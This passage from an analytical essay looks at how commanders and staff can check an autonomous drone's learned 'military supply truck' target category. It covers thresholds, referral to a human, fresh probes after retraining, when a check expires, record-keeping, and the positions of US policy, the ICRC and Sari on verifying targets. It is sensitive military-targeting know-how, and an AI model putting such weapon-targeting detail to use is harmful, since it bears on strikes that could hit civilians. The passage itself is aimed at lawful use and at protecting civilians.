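| Army lorry carrying wounded soldiers, included | Representation error | Refer covered army lorries leaving the front to a person | Cases in which that person can't find out either |
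| Hired lorry full of shells, left out | Representation error | Task the drones against individual lorries that intelligence has identified | Lorries that intelligence misses |
| Empty army lorry, commander undecided | No settled label | Written ruling by the commander | Nothing, if the ruling is clear |

Moving the threshold is the quickest fix, but it isn't Meek's remedy for a boundary error, because it leaves the recogniser unchanged. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.82 would exclude the relief lorry (0.76) and the farmer's lorry (0.81) while keeping the army fuel tanker (0.83). That would cut the five disagreements to three, but the new threshold would work less well on the road than on the twelve lorries on the screen. In the counterfactual preview, a green lorry with a relief emblem scored 0.92, so the drones would still attack a relief lorry that looked like that one.

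Referring doubtful cases to a person may work better. On the invented day with 100 lorries, raising the threshold to 0.9 would spare six wrongly included lorries but also miss six supply trucks. If a person correctly judged those 12 lorries, which scored between 0.7 and 0.9, the drones would spare the same six lorries and still include the six supply trucks. At 12 seconds each, the work would take less than two and a half minutes a day, though the person could not choose when the interruptions came. The person would need a working radio link and some information that the camera lacks. They would never see the two wrongly included lorries that scored above 0.9, or the eight supply trucks that the drones rejected.

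An exclusion, such as an instruction to spare any lorry with a relief emblem, helps only when the drones can detect the emblem. Limits on area and time don't depend on the recogniser. If relief convoys use the road between eight and ten in the morning, keeping the drones away during those hours protects the convoys whatever colour the lorries are, though the commander has to trust the timetable.

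If civilians and army lorries share the road all day and the camera can't separate them, the commander should withdraw the category. The drones could still attack individual lorries that somebody has identified, or a narrower category such as army fuel tankers, which would need its own check.

### Probing again after a fix

If the engineers add the relief lorry to the training pictures, labelled "out", and run the same probe again, a pass would prove very little. Meek showed that a classifier which copies the label of the most similar stored example gets every training example right whenever its features allow. It can do this by memory alone, and might still accept the relief agency's next lorry. Neural networks work differently, but they can also fit a few added pictures without learning what they have in common.

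The staff therefore need relief-lorry pictures that the engineers haven't used. If the recogniser still accepts four in five of them, the staff have a 96 percent chance of catching the error with two new pictures. If the fix mostly worked and the recogniser accepts only one in five, they need 14 for a 95 percent chance.

Some of the fresh probes should show army lorries in the same drab paint. Otherwise, a recogniser that had learned to reject every drab lorry would pass. The old probes are worth rerunning too, because the commander has already classified them and retraining may have introduced errors where the recogniser used to be right. Once the engineers change the recogniser again in response to the fresh probes' results, those probes are no longer fresh.

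### When a passed check expires

A check compares the recogniser's answers with the commander's answer key, and either can go out of date separately. After a software update, the answer key is still valid, so the staff can run the stored pictures through the new version and look for changes. If the commander changes the order, or a new commander takes over, the recogniser's answers still hold, but somebody has to redo the answer key. A new sensor requires new pictures, even of the same lorries.

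A new season or region may require new pictures and new answers. Snow changes how a lorry looks, and in the next valley the relief agency may drive different vehicles. The Patriot's generic missile criteria show the danger of carrying a category from one setting to another. A check also stops being valid when the enemy changes its behaviour, for example by starting to carry its shells in hired vans.

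There is no accepted period for which a check stays valid. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites researchers who consider it an open question how long a legal assessment remains valid after someone activates an autonomous weapon. Sari also notes that the Danish and Norwegian military manuals require an attacker to have sufficiently current intelligence and to keep reassessing an object until the attack, even if it is on an approved target list. The staff could apply the same principle to a category by listing the events that would end its approval and setting an expiry date in case nobody notices them.

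### What to write down

A record lets the next shift see what the commander approved and which differences remain. For the hired lorry, it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | Find and engage military supply trucks on the valley road |
| Case | Hired civilian lorry taking shells to an enemy battery; drone photograph, with facts from an informant |
| Commander's answer | Out from the photograph, in after reading the facts; both given before seeing the system's answer |
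| System's answer | Out, score 0.08; recogniser version 4.2, threshold 0.70, daylight camera |
| Cause | The camera can't see the load |
| Action | Intelligence officer to report individual lorries for separate orders |
| Remaining difference | Other hired lorries will get through, an estimated two a week |
| Accepted by | The commander, with name and time |
| Expires | With any new recogniser, threshold or camera, if the enemy hires more lorries, or after 14 days |

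The staff should keep every batch of probes, including those that passed and those they abandoned. They should also record which probes the engineers used for retraining.

According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a US military instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 already requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction doesn't cover target categories, but a unit could use such records to find out whether a recogniser had changed since its last check.

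### What law and policy ask of the user

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. One of its stated purposes is to set guidelines that minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a decision flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

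*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive again and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid update if it compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, and there appears to be no public report of a new version.

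The revision could affect how the directive treats categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary, questioned whether the current definitions are precise enough for different kinds of target groups. As Sari quotes it, the directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A convoy that the commander has watched on video would presumably count as one, but "any military supply truck in the valley" probably wouldn't. Neither this definition nor the directive's stated purpose mentions exemplar queries, boundary cases or previews.

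In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued in March 2026 with a summary and editorial changes), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that users must understand a weapon's sensors, its target profile and its likely effects in the particular circumstances, including errors and enemy deception. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike would be an indiscriminate attack. So would using it against a type of military vehicle where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

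These are the ICRC's interpretations of existing law, and states disagree about some of them. The passages on understanding don't prescribe a method for acquiring it, so they don't require probing, but they do limit what a commander can do with the results. The commander can accept the military loss of letting some hired lorries through. If the drones treat relief lorries as targets, however, and those lorries are likely to use the road, the commander may not accept the risk and launch anyway under the ICRC's reading.

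The ICRC is also doubtful about this kind of target. It wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, and to places without civilians. In its example, utility trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger a weapon meant for similar trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. The ICRC also says that states must carry out a new legal review when a change in a weapon's functioning, for example through machine learning, affects how it selects or engages targets. Retraining the recogniser could therefore require a new legal review as well as new probes.

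Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and Sari describes this duty as customary law too. States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Norway's manual permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty.

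A recogniser's overall accuracy can hide a failure to meet such a standard. Suppose the lawful targets are exactly the lorries the commander would count. Of the 30 lorries the drones accepted, 22 were lawful targets, or 73 percent. But among the 12 that scored between 0.7 and 0.9, only half were. If the drones had no other information about a lorry in that range, attacking it would fail Norway's test.

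### Whether approving a category is enough

One argument for these checks is that they help a commander foresee what the drones will do. The ICRC expects users to know what could trigger a strike, so it is useful to find out that a relief lorry could.

Sari's comparison of two kinds of weapon supports this view. The Israeli Harpy flies to an area, searches for enemy radars and dives on them. It recognises a target by its hostile radar signal, the same feature that defines the category. Other weapons recognise vehicles by learned visual features that are only proxies for what matters legally, so their reliability depends on how closely those features match the legal criteria. The supply-truck recogniser also relies on visual features, and probes can show how often they cause it to misclassify objects.

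Opponents hold that approving a category is no substitute for judging each target. The ICRC points out that users of these weapons don't choose, and probably won't know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. In the ICRC's view, a requisitioned civilian vehicle can be a target only while the enemy is using it, so a lorry that the enemy requisitions in the morning and returns at noon can't be a target that afternoon. Even with a perfect result on 80 probes, the commander wouldn't know that the lorry had been returned. The ICRC adds that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own.

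Sari agrees that verification concerns the specific object. Deciding that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. The ICRC says that because people must make the legal assessments, they must assess every possible strike before activating the weapon. Sari replies that nobody can verify a specific target before the weapon has found one. If only people could verify targets, and only before activation, every weapon that selects its own targets would be unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after activation and that a machine may carry out part of it if it is capable enough.

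The ICRC's approach is easier to apply where few things could trigger a strike. If an area of sea contains only enemy warships, a commander can assess almost all the possible triggers in advance. A valley road used by farmers, hauliers and relief lorries has far too many to assess, which is why the ICRC wants to keep such weapons out of places like it.

For the supply trucks, the two positions differ most over what a good result permits. On Sari's account, it could count as evidence that the drones can do their share of the verification, although Sari sets no pass mark. The attacker would still have to use a person, other things being equal, if that person could feasibly verify the lorry with more confidence than the machine. On the ICRC's account, even a good result would not justify releasing the drones among civilian lorries that could trigger them. The positions differ less over a bad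 result, because a commander who has seen the drones accept a relief lorry as a target can't later call a strike on one unforeseeable.
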